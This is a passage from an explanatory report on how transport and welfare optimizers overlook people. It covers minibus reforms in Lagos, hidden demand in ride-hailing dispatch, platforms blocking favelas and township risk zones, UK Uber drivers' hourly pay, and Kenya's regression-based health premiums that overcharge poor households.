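| Direct benefit of the new buses to commuters | +1.33 |
| Longer waits for minibuses | −0.26 |
| Lower minibus fares | +0.41 |
| All commuters (rounded) | +1.47 |
| Minibus drivers | −0.75 |
| Commuters and drivers together | +0.72 |

A planner who ignored the minibuses would estimate a benefit of $1.33 million. That is only about 10 per cent below the gain for commuters, but nearly double the net gain for commuters and drivers together. The estimate would also overstate the gains on served routes and miss those on connected routes. On served routes, the minibuses' response reduced passengers' gains by 12 per cent, because the harm from longer waits outweighed the savings from lower fares. On connected routes, some 920,000 commuters each gained about one cent a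 day from lower fares.

Whether the minibuses' response helps or harms commuters depends on the value placed on waiting time. With the corrected value, the response adds $0.14 million to commuters' gains. If all else stayed the same, the value from hypothetical questions would raise the cost of longer waits to about $0.64 million, and the response would harm commuters by about $0.23 million. With the naive value, it would help them by about $0.30 million.

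The economists estimate that 11,840 drivers lost an average of $2.98 a day, a quarter of their income. Of these drivers, 10,040 worked on connected routes, which had no public bus, and they bore about 85 per cent of the total loss. A planner who interviewed only drivers along the new routes would miss most of the loss.

That part of the loss is also the least certain. It follows from a model in which drivers switch routes until all routes at a terminal are equally profitable. Observed fares, queues and departures support this, since they imply similar falls in profit on served and connected routes. But in the driver survey, daily trips fell only about a tenth as much on connected routes as on served ones, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

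Drivers also may not bear the whole loss in the long run. In the model, the associations take most of the profit through registration fees and would have to lower them if drivers started to leave. The economists assign the loss to drivers because they saw no significant change in fees or in how many drivers quit. However, they asked about the registration fee only in the first survey round, so their later evidence on fees covers only the payments drivers make for each trip.

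### How much drivers' losses would have to count

The net gain of $0.72 million gives every dollar the same weight. If each dollar a driver loses has a weight of w, and each dollar a commuter gains has a weight of 1, the total is

1.47 − 0.75w

This reaches zero when w is 1.96. So the reform is worthwhile, leaving out the cost of the buses, unless a dollar lost by a driver counts about twice as much as a dollar gained by a commuter. In an evaluation based on card data, w is zero.

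Low incomes alone would not justify a weight of two for drivers, who took home an average of ₦5,140 on their last day of work in the first survey round, while the commuters in the 2023 experiment earned about ₦3,000 per working day. The concentration of drivers' losses justifies some extra weight, but not a weight of two. If welfare depends on the logarithm of income, losing a quarter of one's income reduces welfare about 15 per cent more than the same total loss spread thinly over many people with that income. A government could still choose a higher weight because it caused the loss, or because the average driver has spent almost 13 years in the trade and may struggle to find other work.

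Björkegren, Duhaut and colleagues (2025) point out in *How private transit responds to public transit* that the losses fall on about 11,000 drivers while more than a million commuters share the gains, which helps to explain why drivers resist such reforms.

Björkegren and colleagues revised their estimates in October 2025. The World Bank's *Who wins when public transit challenges private transit?* reports the new totals, and the Bank's *Impacts of Introducing Public Transportation in Rapidly Growing Cities* (2025) reports that 28 per cent of commuters' gains came from the minibuses' response.

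| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Commuters' gain, $ million a month | 1.47 | 1.84 |
| Share due to the minibuses' response | 10% | 28% |
| Drivers' loss, $ million a month | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Net gain, $ million a month | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Weight on drivers at which it disappears | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The two sets of figures nearly agree on the direct benefit, since taking 28 per cent off $1.84 million leaves $1.32 million, almost exactly the earlier estimate. Nearly all of the revision is therefore in the effect of the minibuses' response, which now gives commuters about $0.37 million more and costs drivers $0.35 million more. This suggests that fare cuts play a larger role, because a lower fare moves money from drivers to passengers and barely changes the net gain.

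Both versions look much worse after subtracting the $2.26 million a month it costs to run the buses and terminals. But commuters' gains already exclude what they pay in fares, and those fares cover part of the cost. The World Bank's 2025 brief estimates fare revenue at $1.17 to $1.33 million for a later period. If this is a monthly figure, counting it would cut the shortfall from about $1.5 million to between $0.2 and $0.4 million. The brief also gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.4 to 1.57, but this divides commuters' gains by fare revenue. Dividing them by operating costs gives about 0.8.

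### Setting fares on informal routes

A city could also try to improve the minibuses it already has. *Informal and Privatized Transit* (Jalota and Tsao, 2026) models a city where each driver picks the most profitable route and each passenger chooses between a minibus and an alternative such as walking.

An example with 100 minibuses and two routes during one morning peak shows what can go wrong. On the short route, 10 minibuses could carry all 1,000 passengers, at a profit of ₦100 per passenger. The long route has 1,800 passengers and needs 90 minibuses, each carrying 20 people at a profit of ₦50 per passenger. If all 100 drivers choose the short route, each earns ₦1,000. No driver would earn more by moving to the long route, so its 1,800 passengers have no minibus. Sending 10 minibuses to the short route and 90 to the long route would serve all 2,800 passengers.

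Jalota and Tsao prove that drivers' choices can reduce ridership to as little as 1 ÷ (1 + r) of the maximum, where r is the highest profit per passenger on any route divided by the lowest. In Nalasopara, an Indian city whose minibus system they studied, r is 3, so the worst case is a quarter of the maximum. Their simulations found smaller but substantial losses there.

An authority could correct this with tolls on profitable routes and subsidies on the others, at no net cost. But it would have to monitor where each driver works, which is difficult in an industry without records. Fares are easier to control, since regulators or drivers' associations already set them in many cities.

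If the authority only wants to maximize ridership, it can get arbitrarily close to the maximum by setting fares barely above operating cost, with slight differences between routes to steer the drivers. In the example, it could set the profit per passenger at ₦1 on the short route and ₦5 on the long one. With 10 drivers on the short route and 90 on the long one, every passenger gets a seat and each driver earns ₦100 instead of ₦1,000. Drivers' income falls towards its minimum because the objective omits it, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would suggest.

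Paying drivers more need not reduce the number of trips. With profits of ₦10 and ₦50 per passenger, all 2,800 people still travel and each driver earns ₦1,000, as much as before the change. An authority that gave even a tiny weight to drivers' profit would prefer these fares. Jalota and Tsao also consider a minimum income for drivers, and show that fares can still achieve the highest ridership that minimum allows.

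That ridership may be lower than without the minimum if minibuses are scarce, because higher fares make people less willing to queue or to travel at an inconvenient time. Ridership also does not measure what passengers pay. It is the same under both sets of fares, although passengers on the long route pay ₦45 more under the second.

### Putting minibuses on the map

To set such fares, an authority needs to know the demand, travel time and operating cost on every route. A map of the routes is a first step, and Nairobi had one years before Lagos. In the Digital Matatus project, named after the city's minibuses, researchers from the University of Nairobi, Columbia University and MIT worked with the design firm Groupshot. Students rode the routes with GPS-equipped phones and recorded where the vehicles stopped. In 2014, the team published the map and released the data in GTFS, a file format that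 journey-planning apps can read. Google added the routes to its maps in 2015.

With open route data, a planner can see that a neighbourhood without public buses may still have transport. The data do not show how many people use it or what drivers earn, and they go out of date as routes change.

Vehicle trackers can provide a continuous record. In Johannesburg, where minibuses are the main transport for 40 per cent of households, researchers obtained GPS data from a company that finances the vehicles. According to a World Bank blog post, the data cover more than 19,000 minibuses and 40 million trips over ten months. Because they come from a single lender, they probably omit minibuses whose owners paid in cash or borrowed elsewhere. Trackers also do not record what a driver takes home after fuel, fees and fines, which the economists in Lagos had to learn by asking.

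## What a ride-hailing platform records about riders and drivers

In Lagos, economists had to send out staff with GPS trackers to learn where minibuses ran. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber, Lyft and Bolt get much better data automatically, because every request, trip and payment goes through an app. Their optimizers can use these detailed records, but the records cover only people who use the app.

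### How dispatch works

Dispatch is the process of assigning drivers to riders. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lyft does this in each region, in cycles of a few seconds. Software lists the riders still waiting and the drivers who are free, then scores each feasible pair on factors such as predicted pickup time, trip duration and pay. An algorithm then looks for the set of pairs with the highest total score in which no rider or driver appears more than once.

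Matching all the riders and cars together can give a shorter total wait than sending each rider the nearest car. Suppose Ana is 2 minutes from a red car and 3 minutes from a blue one, while Ben is 3 minutes from the red car and 9 minutes from the blue one. If Ana gets the red car, Ben waits 9 minutes and the total wait is 11 minutes. If Ana gets the blue car, both wait 3 minutes and the total is 6.

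The score depends on the objective. *LLM-ODDR* (Lyu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual objectives as raising profit, lowering travel costs, shortening passengers' waits and improving fairness. Platforms may also send idle cars towards places where past demand was high.

A score can include the value of having a car at the destination afterwards. *Learned spatial opportunity cost admission for ride-hailing with calibrated thresholds* (Mo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an idle car downtown and a passenger who offers $19 for a ride to the airport. At the airport, the car would have an 80 per cent chance of a $20 return fare, worth $16 on average. If it stays downtown, it can expect to earn $30.23. Accepting the ride therefore costs 30.23 − 16 = $14.23 in future income, and the operator should accept because the fare is higher than that. In a replay of ten New York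 workdays, a policy that estimates such costs earned 6.5 to 20.6 per cent more than accepting every feasible ride.

Lyft drivers can refuse an offer or let it expire, after 10 or 20 seconds for example, and the rider then has to wait for a later cycle. Suppose drivers accept trips to a certain settlement only 20 per cent of the time and each refusal takes 15 seconds. A rider then needs five offers on average and loses about a minute to refusals. If the platform sends the request to three drivers at once, the chance that at least one accepts rises to 49 per cent. Ekbatani and colleagues simulated this approach with Lyft data and found that it shortened matching times and produced more matches, assuming drivers stayed as willing to accept.

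An optimizer can also multiply each score by the predicted probability that the driver will accept the trip. If two trips are equally valuable but drivers accept the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the optimizer offers the first trip to the only free driver. This saves time on average, but riders whom drivers often refuse also have their trips offered less often.

### Requests are not wishes

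Researchers often have data only on completed trips. *Sequential Decision-making for Ride-hailing Fleet Control* (2025) uses recorded New York taxi trips as customer requests in its simulations, which leaves out anyone who looked for a taxi and did not find one. A platform's own log can also include requests that nobody served, as Mo and colleagues assume in their model. But it still omits people who have no smartphone or accepted means of payment, who don't request rides because they cannot afford them, or who have stopped opening the app because drivers never come.

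Statisticians call demand data *censored* when a shortage of supply hides part of the demand. *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines *real demand* for shared bikes and scooters as the number of users who would arrive to pick up a vehicle if supply were unlimited, and *observed demand* as the number of successful pickups recorded.

Suppose a platform divides 90 idle cars between a city centre and an informal settlement, and 1,000 people in each place want a ride that evening. As in the earlier bus example, the benefit in each place grows with the logarithm of the number of cars, so the optimizer divides the cars in proportion to demand. The table shows how many cars the settlement gets, depending on whom the optimizer counts. Each row covers a subset of the people in the row above.

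| People counted | City centre | Settlement | Cars for the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a ride | 1,000 | 1,000 | 45 |
| Have a smartphone and a way to pay | 900 | 600 | 36 |
| Can afford the fare | 800 | 300 | 25 |
| Still request rides | 800 | 100 | 10 |
| Get a ride | 720 | 30 | 4 |

A model trained on requests sends the settlement 10 cars, and one trained on completed trips sends it 4. With only 4 cars, more residents give up on the app, and the next month's log shows even less demand.

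Whether each of these omissions is a mistake depends on the objective. The company loses money by overlooking the 200 residents who could pay but have given up, so that omission is a failure of direct alignment. Leaving out the 300 residents who have a phone but cannot afford the fare is consistent with maximizing profit, and they would count only under a social objective.

Hidden demand also affects trips *to* the settlement. Suppose the $19 ride in Mo and colleagues' example goes there instead of to the airport. If cars came regularly, the driver would have the same 80 per cent chance of a return fare from residents, but the optimizer estimates only 10 per cent from the log. It therefore values the chance of a return fare at $2 instead of $16, raises the estimated cost of accepting to $28.23, and rejects the ride. A cleaner who works downtown then can't get a ride home because her neighbours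 are missing from the data.

Refusing that one trip may be correct, since residents who no longer open the app will not request the return ride. The platform can learn what these residents would do only if it sends cars for long enough that the residents notice.

### Estimating hidden demand

Statistical methods can recover part of the missing demand. In *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes*, Gammelli and Rodrigues (2020) train a model to account for the possibility that supply limited the recorded trips. If users took five bikes from a station that had more, demand was five, but if they took all five bikes it had, demand was at least five. A censored model treats the second figure as a minimum, so a prediction of twelve does not count as an error. Yang and colleagues warn that such methods may perform worse where shortages last a long time, because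 most observations are then only minimums.

Yang and colleagues estimate demand from how long vehicles stand unused. Suppose a street corner gets two scooters an hour, one at a time, and somebody takes each after 10 minutes on average. If users arrive at random at a steady rate, about six arrive each hour, although the records show only two trips. The method uses a queueing model in which the vehicles wait for users. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated data, where the real demand was known.

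People may also walk to a vehicle some distance away, which makes demand appear in the wrong place. *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (Paul, Flynn and Overney, 2023), a study with city planners in Providence, Rhode Island, therefore models how users choose between scooters as well as how many users there are.

These methods are most useful where vehicles are sometimes available. They provide little information about demand at a corner where no scooter has ever stood, and they leave out people without the app. In the table above, they could help an analyst who has only the 30 completed trips estimate that 100 people requested a ride, a number already available to a platform with a full request log. The 200 people who gave up are harder to estimate because they would not appear in the data even on an evening when a few extra cars were nearby.

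### Blocked favelas and risk zones

Some platforms have deliberately limited service in informal settlements, usually citing safety. Uber entered Brazil in 2014, and two years later a wave of attacks killed at least 16 drivers, according to a book by Mike Isaac cited in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Uber Returns to Brazil’s Favelas*. Uber declined to comment on the figure. The company began blocking trips to and from favelas, Brazil's informal settlements. In 2019, it acknowledged that it was still blocking neighbourhoods with a high percentage of unfinished rides, including most favelas.

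The danger to drivers was real, but unfinished rides are a poor measure of it. A driver may cancel because a street is steep or unpaved, or because of the area's reputation. Once the platform blocks a neighbourhood, no new rides there can improve its record.

Uber later described a narrower policy in a statement to Simões for *Os brasileiros que perdem corridas de transporte de aplicativos*, saying its app may block requests from areas with public-security problems on certain days and at certain times. Its competitor 99 said it identifies risk zones from government security data, its own records and drivers' reports, and lets drivers decline trips there without penalty, but does not block fixed areas. It also said that drivers cancel about as often in these zones as elsewhere. That comparison may not include trips that drivers declined from the start, and it cannot include people who have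 stopped requesting rides.

Bolt introduced a similar system in South Africa in 2025. Its map for drivers marks "High Risk" and "Unsafe" zones, and drivers can decline rides there without penalty. Stuff South Africa's *Bolt adds high risk and unsafe zones to map* (2025) links the change to the murder of an Uber driver, Mthokozisi Mvelase, who was picking up a passenger at a mall in Soweto, a large township near Johannesburg. Bolt did not explain how the two kinds of zone differ or where its data come from. More such maps may follow. MyBroadband's *New safety platform could help e-hailing drivers under attack in South Africa* (2026) reports that the company Community Wolf has developed risk scores for a grid covering the whole country from police data, private security reports, app users' reports, surveys and features such as street lights. The scores already appear in a safety app, and the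 company has begun talks with insurers and delivery firms.

Trip counts can also be low for reasons outside the platform's control. After taxi drivers burned ride-hailing cars in Soweto, the two groups of drivers agreed to a ceasefire that barred ride-hailing pickups inside malls for three months, according to TechCabal's *Taxi drivers ban Uber, Bolt from Soweto malls for three months*. A demand model without data on the agreement would misread the missing pickups as a loss of interest among shoppers.

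Court records are a poor measure of how often drivers refuse to enter favelas, because few people would sue over one cancelled ride. Paixão (2025), in *Direito à cidade como direito fundamental e a ineficácia social*, examined 25 appeal rulings from Rio de Janeiro's state court between 2020 and 2025 and found only three about such refusals by Uber drivers. Paixão also found that the court treated these refusals as individual consumer disputes, without considering whether they limited a whole neighbourhood's access to the city.

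### Places that gained a service

Local services provide some evidence of the demand that platforms missed. Residents of Brasilândia, a São Paulo district of 260,000 people, were among those who saw a message in Uber's app that the service was unavailable, according to The Brazilian Report. Alvimar da Silva, who had driven for Uber for six months, started a local alternative in 2017, now called JaUbra. Mann reported in The Rio Times that around fifty drivers had registered. JaUbra accepts bookings by phone call and payment in cash or petrol (Global Citizen), so it can serve people without a smartphone or a bank card. Fifty drivers are few for such a large district, but they show some demand where Uber's log would have had no trips.

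In 2019, Uber used Heliópolis, the largest favela in São Paulo, to test a way of returning to favelas. Uber, residents and a favela organization chose eight virtual pickup points and one physical stop with a bench and Wi-Fi, all in places they considered safer. Uber also made a smaller version of its app for phones with little memory. A cleaner told Bloomberg Businessweek that visiting relatives there had become much easier, but a driver who lived in Heliópolis said he still avoided some parts of it. Uber had not decided how to repeat the project elsewhere, because each favela needed its own plan.

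Ride-hailing can also help people whom conventional taxis neglected. Taxi drivers had avoided Brasilândia too, so residents did not lose an existing service when Uber stayed away. The ride-hailing company 99 says that 60 per cent of its rides take place in the outskirts of Brazilian cities. In a 2024 Datafolha poll cited by Paixão, 41 per cent of Brazilians said they regularly used ride-hailing apps. Among users, 89 per cent reported getting around more independently and 80 per cent felt safer going out alone.

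The Outlier reports that in a survey of about 13,700 people in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, most regular users of ride-hailing relied mainly on minibuses. So ride-hailing there also serves people who would not otherwise drive. But almost two thirds of respondents never used it, and the survey included areas far from the big cities, where the apps offer little service.

### What platforms know about drivers

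A platform can record a driver's location, trips, fares and refusals. It usually has no record of what the driver spends on fuel or owes on the car. If a driver rents another person's account, the trips appear under the owner's name. Bolt uses random selfie checks to catch this, but the checks don't show how much of the fare the driver has to hand over. The app also doesn't record the street taxi or minibus that a rider takes after giving up, so the platform can't tell a customer lost to a competitor from one who stayed at home.

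Drivers also know things about places that the app does not record. One driver in Cape Town said that before a trip to the township of Khayelitsha, he phones the passenger to ask for the exact location, the number of people and whether the area is safe (MyBroadband). If he then cancels, the platform may record only the cancellation.

### Uber drivers' pay in the UK

Unpaid waiting is different because the platform has the data but doesn't have to count it. The best evidence comes from *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025). UK data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. With help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, 258 Uber drivers did so and gave the researchers records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

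Uber used to calculate fares from distance and time, and it kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25 per cent. In February 2023, it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and drivers' accounts suggest that the rest of the UK followed by that summer. Under this system, an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

Binns and colleagues calculate hourly pay in two ways. One follows Uber in counting only the time drivers spend on trips or on the way to a pickup. The other also counts the time they spend waiting in the app for a request, which the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 is working time.

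| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| With waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

These figures imply that drivers spent about 60 per cent of their working time on trips or pickups before the change and 53 per cent after it. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits between trips, which Uber's measure excludes. Because Uber does not pay for this time, it can shorten passengers' waits by having more drivers waiting, at little cost to itself. All the pay figures are before fuel, insurance and maintenance.

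Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, as the company has said, but its median share rose to 29 per cent. It took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others. Its share was larger on expensive trips. Of 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour in the later year and 21 earned more.

Pay also became harder to predict, at least for a time. The researchers trained a model on each year's trips to predict pay in the next. They measured its accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative if guessing the average would be better. R² was 0.84 for 2022 but −54 for 2023, the year dynamic pricing began. It was 0.89 for 2024, so experienced drivers could probably have learned the new pattern by then.

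The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. The number of drivers and the demand for rides were changing too, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The sample is also small compared with the UK's 100,000 Uber drivers.

Uber said it did not recognize the figures. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the year before, and that each driver gets a weekly summary of how Uber and the driver split the fares. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer, so the earnings figure does not contradict the study. The TUC, a federation of British trade unions, quotes a driver who used to work 10 hours and now works 12.

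Drivers elsewhere may face similar changes, but the evidence is less precise. Binns and colleagues cite Qadri and D'Ignazio's research on how drivers in Jakarta develop their own understanding of where and when to find work, which sometimes conflicts with the platform's. That research does not measure pay. To audit hourly pay in Jakarta or Lagos, researchers would need to ask drivers about fuel, car rental and debts as well as collect their trip records.

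### Fairness among recorded riders

Some researchers have designed dispatch systems that pursue fairness as well as speed. *HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) describes one that learns by trial and error in simulations that use recorded orders. Its objective rewards short waits and penalizes differences between actual waits and a fairness benchmark for each area and hour. A constraint limits how often it sends drivers to areas they do not like.

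Jiang and colleagues tested HCRide on 1.07 million orders from Shenzhen and 214,000 from New York. The table shows the improvements over a simple method that minimizes waits only in the current time slot.

| Reduction compared with the simple method | Shenzhen | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Unfairness between areas | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Unfairness within areas | 16.7% | 20.0% |
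| Orders that send drivers to areas they do not prefer | 19.5% | 24.4% |

In Shenzhen, the share of orders that went against drivers' preferences fell from 18.2 to about 14.7 per cent. HCRide improved all these measures at once, so in these simulations fairness did not require longer average waits. The improvement over the best earlier methods was smaller, with waits about 2 per cent shorter in both cities.

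The system infers drivers' preferences from where they have worked, so a driver may appear to prefer an area only because the platform often sent them there. The system also does not distinguish drivers who dislike an area from those who fear it. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a woman who drives for Uber in the English Midlands told Sharp that she feels unsafe in areas where men can work. Respecting her preference protects her but reduces service for the people who live in those areas.

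This reduction counts as fair under HCRide's benchmark, which allows longer waits in areas with more passengers for each driver who prefers to work there. Suppose 100 people an hour want a ride in a wealthy district that 50 drivers like, and another 100 want one in a settlement that only 10 drivers like. If a fair wait in the wealthy district is 4 minutes, a fair wait in the settlement is 20 minutes, unless the designers adjust the benchmark. The fairness term penalizes waits shorter than the benchmark as well as longer ones, so it would treat a 10-minute wait in the settlement as less fair than a 20-minute one.

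The benchmark also depends on recorded passengers. If only 20 of the 100 people in the settlement request a ride, both places have two passengers per driver and a fair wait of 4 minutes. The system can then achieve perfect fairness by picking up those 20 people within 4 minutes. The other 80 have no recorded wait, so they do not affect the result.

LLM-ODDR, a system that uses a language model for dispatch, tries to balance the platform's revenue with fairness in drivers' incomes, but its data on each driver include only completed orders, trip earnings and the like, not costs. If two drivers each earn $40 in fares and one of them pays $25 to rent the car, the system would treat them as equally well off.

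A platform could look for missing riders by comparing requests per resident across districts, but this would require accurate population figures. If the population grid missed most of a settlement's residents, as the grids for Lagos and Nairobi did, requests per resident would appear much too high, and a badly served settlement could look ordinary.

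## Predicting the incomes of informal workers

A government that wants to charge informal workers according to their income usually doesn't know what they earn. In Kenya, salaried workers with payslips make up only 17 per cent of the workforce, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. Since October 2024, the other 83 per cent have owed health premiums based on incomes that a statistical model estimates from their roofs, toilets and radios.

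### How a proxy means test works

These estimates use a method called the proxy means test. Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, and a colleague proposed it in the mid-1990s as a way to decide who should get social assistance. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, lists Egypt, Indonesia and Rwanda among the countries that have since used such tests.

A statistics office surveys a sample of households, recording their traits and everything they consume. Analysts usually predict consumption rather than income because people report what they spend more reliably than what they earn. They fit a linear regression, which gives each trait a coefficient, and then use the coefficients to estimate consumption for households outside the survey. The regression normally predicts the logarithm of consumption, so that a few very rich households do not dominate the fit.

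Suppose a regression starts at 8.0, adds 0.2 for a tiled roof and 0.3 for a fridge, and subtracts 0.1 for each child. A couple with three children, a tiled roof and no fridge scores 8.0 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 7.9. This corresponds to about 2,700 shillings (e^7.9) a month per person, or 13,500 for the family. A premium of 2.75 per cent would be KSh371. If the family owned a fridge, the premium would be KSh501.

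### Why the poorest look richer than they are

Two families can give identical answers to the questionnaire even though one consumes KSh10,000 a month and the other KSh30,000. A model given only the answers must produce the same estimate for both. The estimate that minimizes squared error is their average, KSh20,000, which is twice what the poorer family consumes. Across the whole population, this averaging makes predictions less spread out than actual consumption, an effect called shrinkage toward the mean.

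Its size follows from the model's fit. Let y be the logarithm of a household's true consumption, ŷ the prediction, and e = y − ŷ the error. The fit, R², is the share of the variation in y that the predictions account for:

R² = Var(ŷ) ÷ Var(y)

A least-squares regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its predictions, since otherwise a different set of coefficients would fit better. The covariance of ŷ and y is therefore

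Cov(ŷ, y) = Cov(ŷ, ŷ + e) = Var(ŷ)

The straight line that best describes how predictions vary with true consumption has the slope Cov(ŷ, y) ÷ Var(y), which equals R². If m is the average of y, the expected prediction for a household with true value y is

m + R² × (y − m)

This is exact if the relationship is linear, as it is when y and ŷ are jointly normal, and otherwise it is an approximation. A household's expected prediction is therefore only R² times as far from the average as its true value is.

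Lighthouse Reports' reconstruction of the Kenyan model, described below, has an R² of 0.46 in rural areas. For a rural household whose log consumption is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, the model therefore predicts, on average, a value only 0.46 × 1.5 = 0.69 standard deviations below it, which is 0.81 standard deviations too high. If one standard deviation of log consumption is 0.6, the model overestimates the household's consumption by a factor of e^(0.81 × 0.6), or about 1.63, and a premium proportional to predicted consumption is 63 per cent too high.

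The table applies this to a population in which a household with average log consumption consumes KSh30,000 a month. It also shows the result for an R² of 0.66, the fit in urban Kenya.

| Standard deviations from the average | True monthly consumption, KSh | Correct 2.75% premium | Typical premium, R² = 0.46 | Typical premium, R² = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 12,200 | 335 | 545 | 455 |
| −0.5 | 22,200 | 611 | 719 | 677 |
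| 0 | 30,000 | 825 | 825 | 825 |
| +1.5 | 73,800 | 2,029 | 1,248 | 1,494 |

With the weaker fit, the poorest household in the table pays KSh210 too much and the richest pays KSh781 too little. Under the same assumption as in the widow example, the poorest household's effective weight is about 60% of what it should be.

This error can arise even when the regression is sound. Among households with the same prediction, true consumption equals the prediction on average, so an analyst who checks the model this way will find no bias. The error appears only when someone groups households by their true consumption, which an official without income records cannot do.

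Dividing each prediction's distance from the average by 0.46 would remove the shrinkage, making the expected prediction correct at every level of consumption, but it would also magnify the random part of each error. With normally distributed data and the same spread of 0.6, about one household in six would then owe at least 1.9 times the correct premium, and another one in six would owe about half of it or less.

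Shrinkage does much less damage when a programme needs only a ranking. If a ministry pays grants to the quarter of households with the lowest predictions, pulling every prediction towards the average by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. The ministry will still make mistakes, because the proxies rank some households wrongly. A fixed poverty line is riskier, because shrinkage can move a poor household's prediction above the line. With an R² of 0.46 and normally distributed data, only about 16 per cent of households have predictions below the income level that separates the poorest quarter from the rest, so the model misses at least a third of that quarter. Errors matter even more when predictions set premiums, because every error changes what somebody pays.

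### Kenya's health premiums

Kenya's previous insurer, the National Hospital Insurance Fund (NHIF), deducted contributions from salaries and let informal workers join voluntarily for a flat KSh500 a month. The Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced it in October 2024. Registration became compulsory, and every household now owes 2.75 per cent of its income, with a minimum of KSh300 a month. Employers deduct this from employees' gross pay. For everyone else, SHA estimates income with a proxy means test called the Means Testing Instrument.

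The government published the formula in March 2024 without listing the household traits it uses. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom, requested the details and complained to the ombudsman when SHA did not answer. In November 2025, SHA disclosed the formula and its 43 variables, but not their coefficients. It also confirmed that the model was trained on the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey, which covered 17,000 households. SHA describes the model as a linear regression with separate versions for urban and rural households, though news reports call it an AI system.

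The reporters obtained the survey and fitted the same kind of regression to 80 per cent of the households, then tested it on the rest. They published the results with The Guardian in May 2026. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work.

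The reconstructed model overpredicted consumption for 80 per cent of the poorest households and predicted it correctly for 16 per cent. It underpredicted consumption for more than 60 per cent of the wealthiest. These results are close to what the fit alone would imply. In the rural example above, if the data were normally distributed, about 95 per cent of households 1.5 standard deviations below the average would get predictions at least slightly too high.

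The model also placed 39 per cent of the poorest 40 per cent of households above that group. This is the exclusion error, the share of people who should qualify but are classified as not qualifying. Among the poorest quarter, it was more than half. Kenya's model is not unusually bad for its kind. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian aid agency that found exclusion errors of 44 to 71 per cent in four countries, although studies often define the poor differently.

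The reconstruction misclassified some poor households as not poor much more often than others. The error was more common among households that had electricity, lived in a richer county, consisted mostly of women, or had a head who had finished secondary school. Households with these traits are less often poor, and the regression gives each household roughly the average income for its traits.

One couple in the survey, an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County, drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals. They also have a covered toilet and a radio, and the husband completed a year of vocational school. Under the reconstructed model, they would pay more than 2.5 times the correct premium. The model's income estimate for a young farmhand in Meru County who walks four kilometres to work is nearly twice her actual income, partly because she finished high school and has electricity.

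Bills that look small can still be hard to pay. Peris Nduta, who washes other people's clothes in Nairobi, broke her leg and needed an operation. SHA assessed her at KSh650 a month, but the hospital told her to pay for a whole year, KSh7,800. Her friends raised less than half, and the hospital sent her home for a week before operating.

A community health promoter who registers families in a poor part of Nairobi told the reporters that most of them are also assigned a premium of KSh650. The Elephant calculates that this can take 10 per cent or more of the income of people below the poverty line. That share depends heavily on household size, because the official line is set per adult. At the urban line of KSh7,193, KSh650 is 9 per cent of consumption for a person living alone, but only about 2.3 per cent for four adults sharing a home. Households far below the line pay a larger share.

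### Which errors the government preferred

A designer can move a model's errors from one group to another, for instance by lowering all its predictions so that fewer poor households owe too much and more rich ones owe too little. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the instrument's early design, told the reporters that the government chose to classify the rich correctly and accepted that this would overcharge more of the poor. He reasoned that rich people would never report an undercharge, while poor people would appeal an overcharge.

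The argument is sensible about incentives, but it assumes that people who are charged too much know it, have time to appeal and get a fair hearing. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, writing for Africa Uncensored, describe the choice as prioritizing the correct assessment of the wealthy. An engineer who helped build the model told the reporters that the government had asked whether it could be made to raise more revenue. This is one anonymous account, but if it is accurate, the government was pursuing two objectives, universal coverage and revenue. Premiums that closely match people's ability to pay help achieve universal coverage, but overestimates can raise more revenue if people pay.

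### The consultants' warning

SHA hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the instrument before the launch. IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and criticized the survey for covering too many middle-income households and very few in the poorest areas. It also considered the data out of date after several economic shocks, and wrote that without new data the system was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people could afford.

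There was no new national data, so IDinsight proposed a two-step model. It first sorts households into low, middle and high incomes, then assigns them to narrower bands. Fixed rules then override some results. For example, a household whose head is retired or not working goes into the KSh5,000 to KSh10,000 band. IDinsight reported a 7 per cent improvement in predictions for low-income households, but said it could not guarantee that the model as a whole would improve. It delivered the code at the end of September 2024, days before the launch.

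When the reporters rebuilt this version, they found it less accurate than the original, including for low-income households. The original put 54 per cent in the correct band and the revised version 47 per cent. Both evaluations could be right, because IDinsight had collected its own data while the reporters used the 2021 survey. A rule that suits the economy of 2024 could perform worse on households surveyed in 2021. It is unclear whether SHA ever adopted the changes, since its November 2025 disclosure described the original regression.

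### How far to trust the reconstruction

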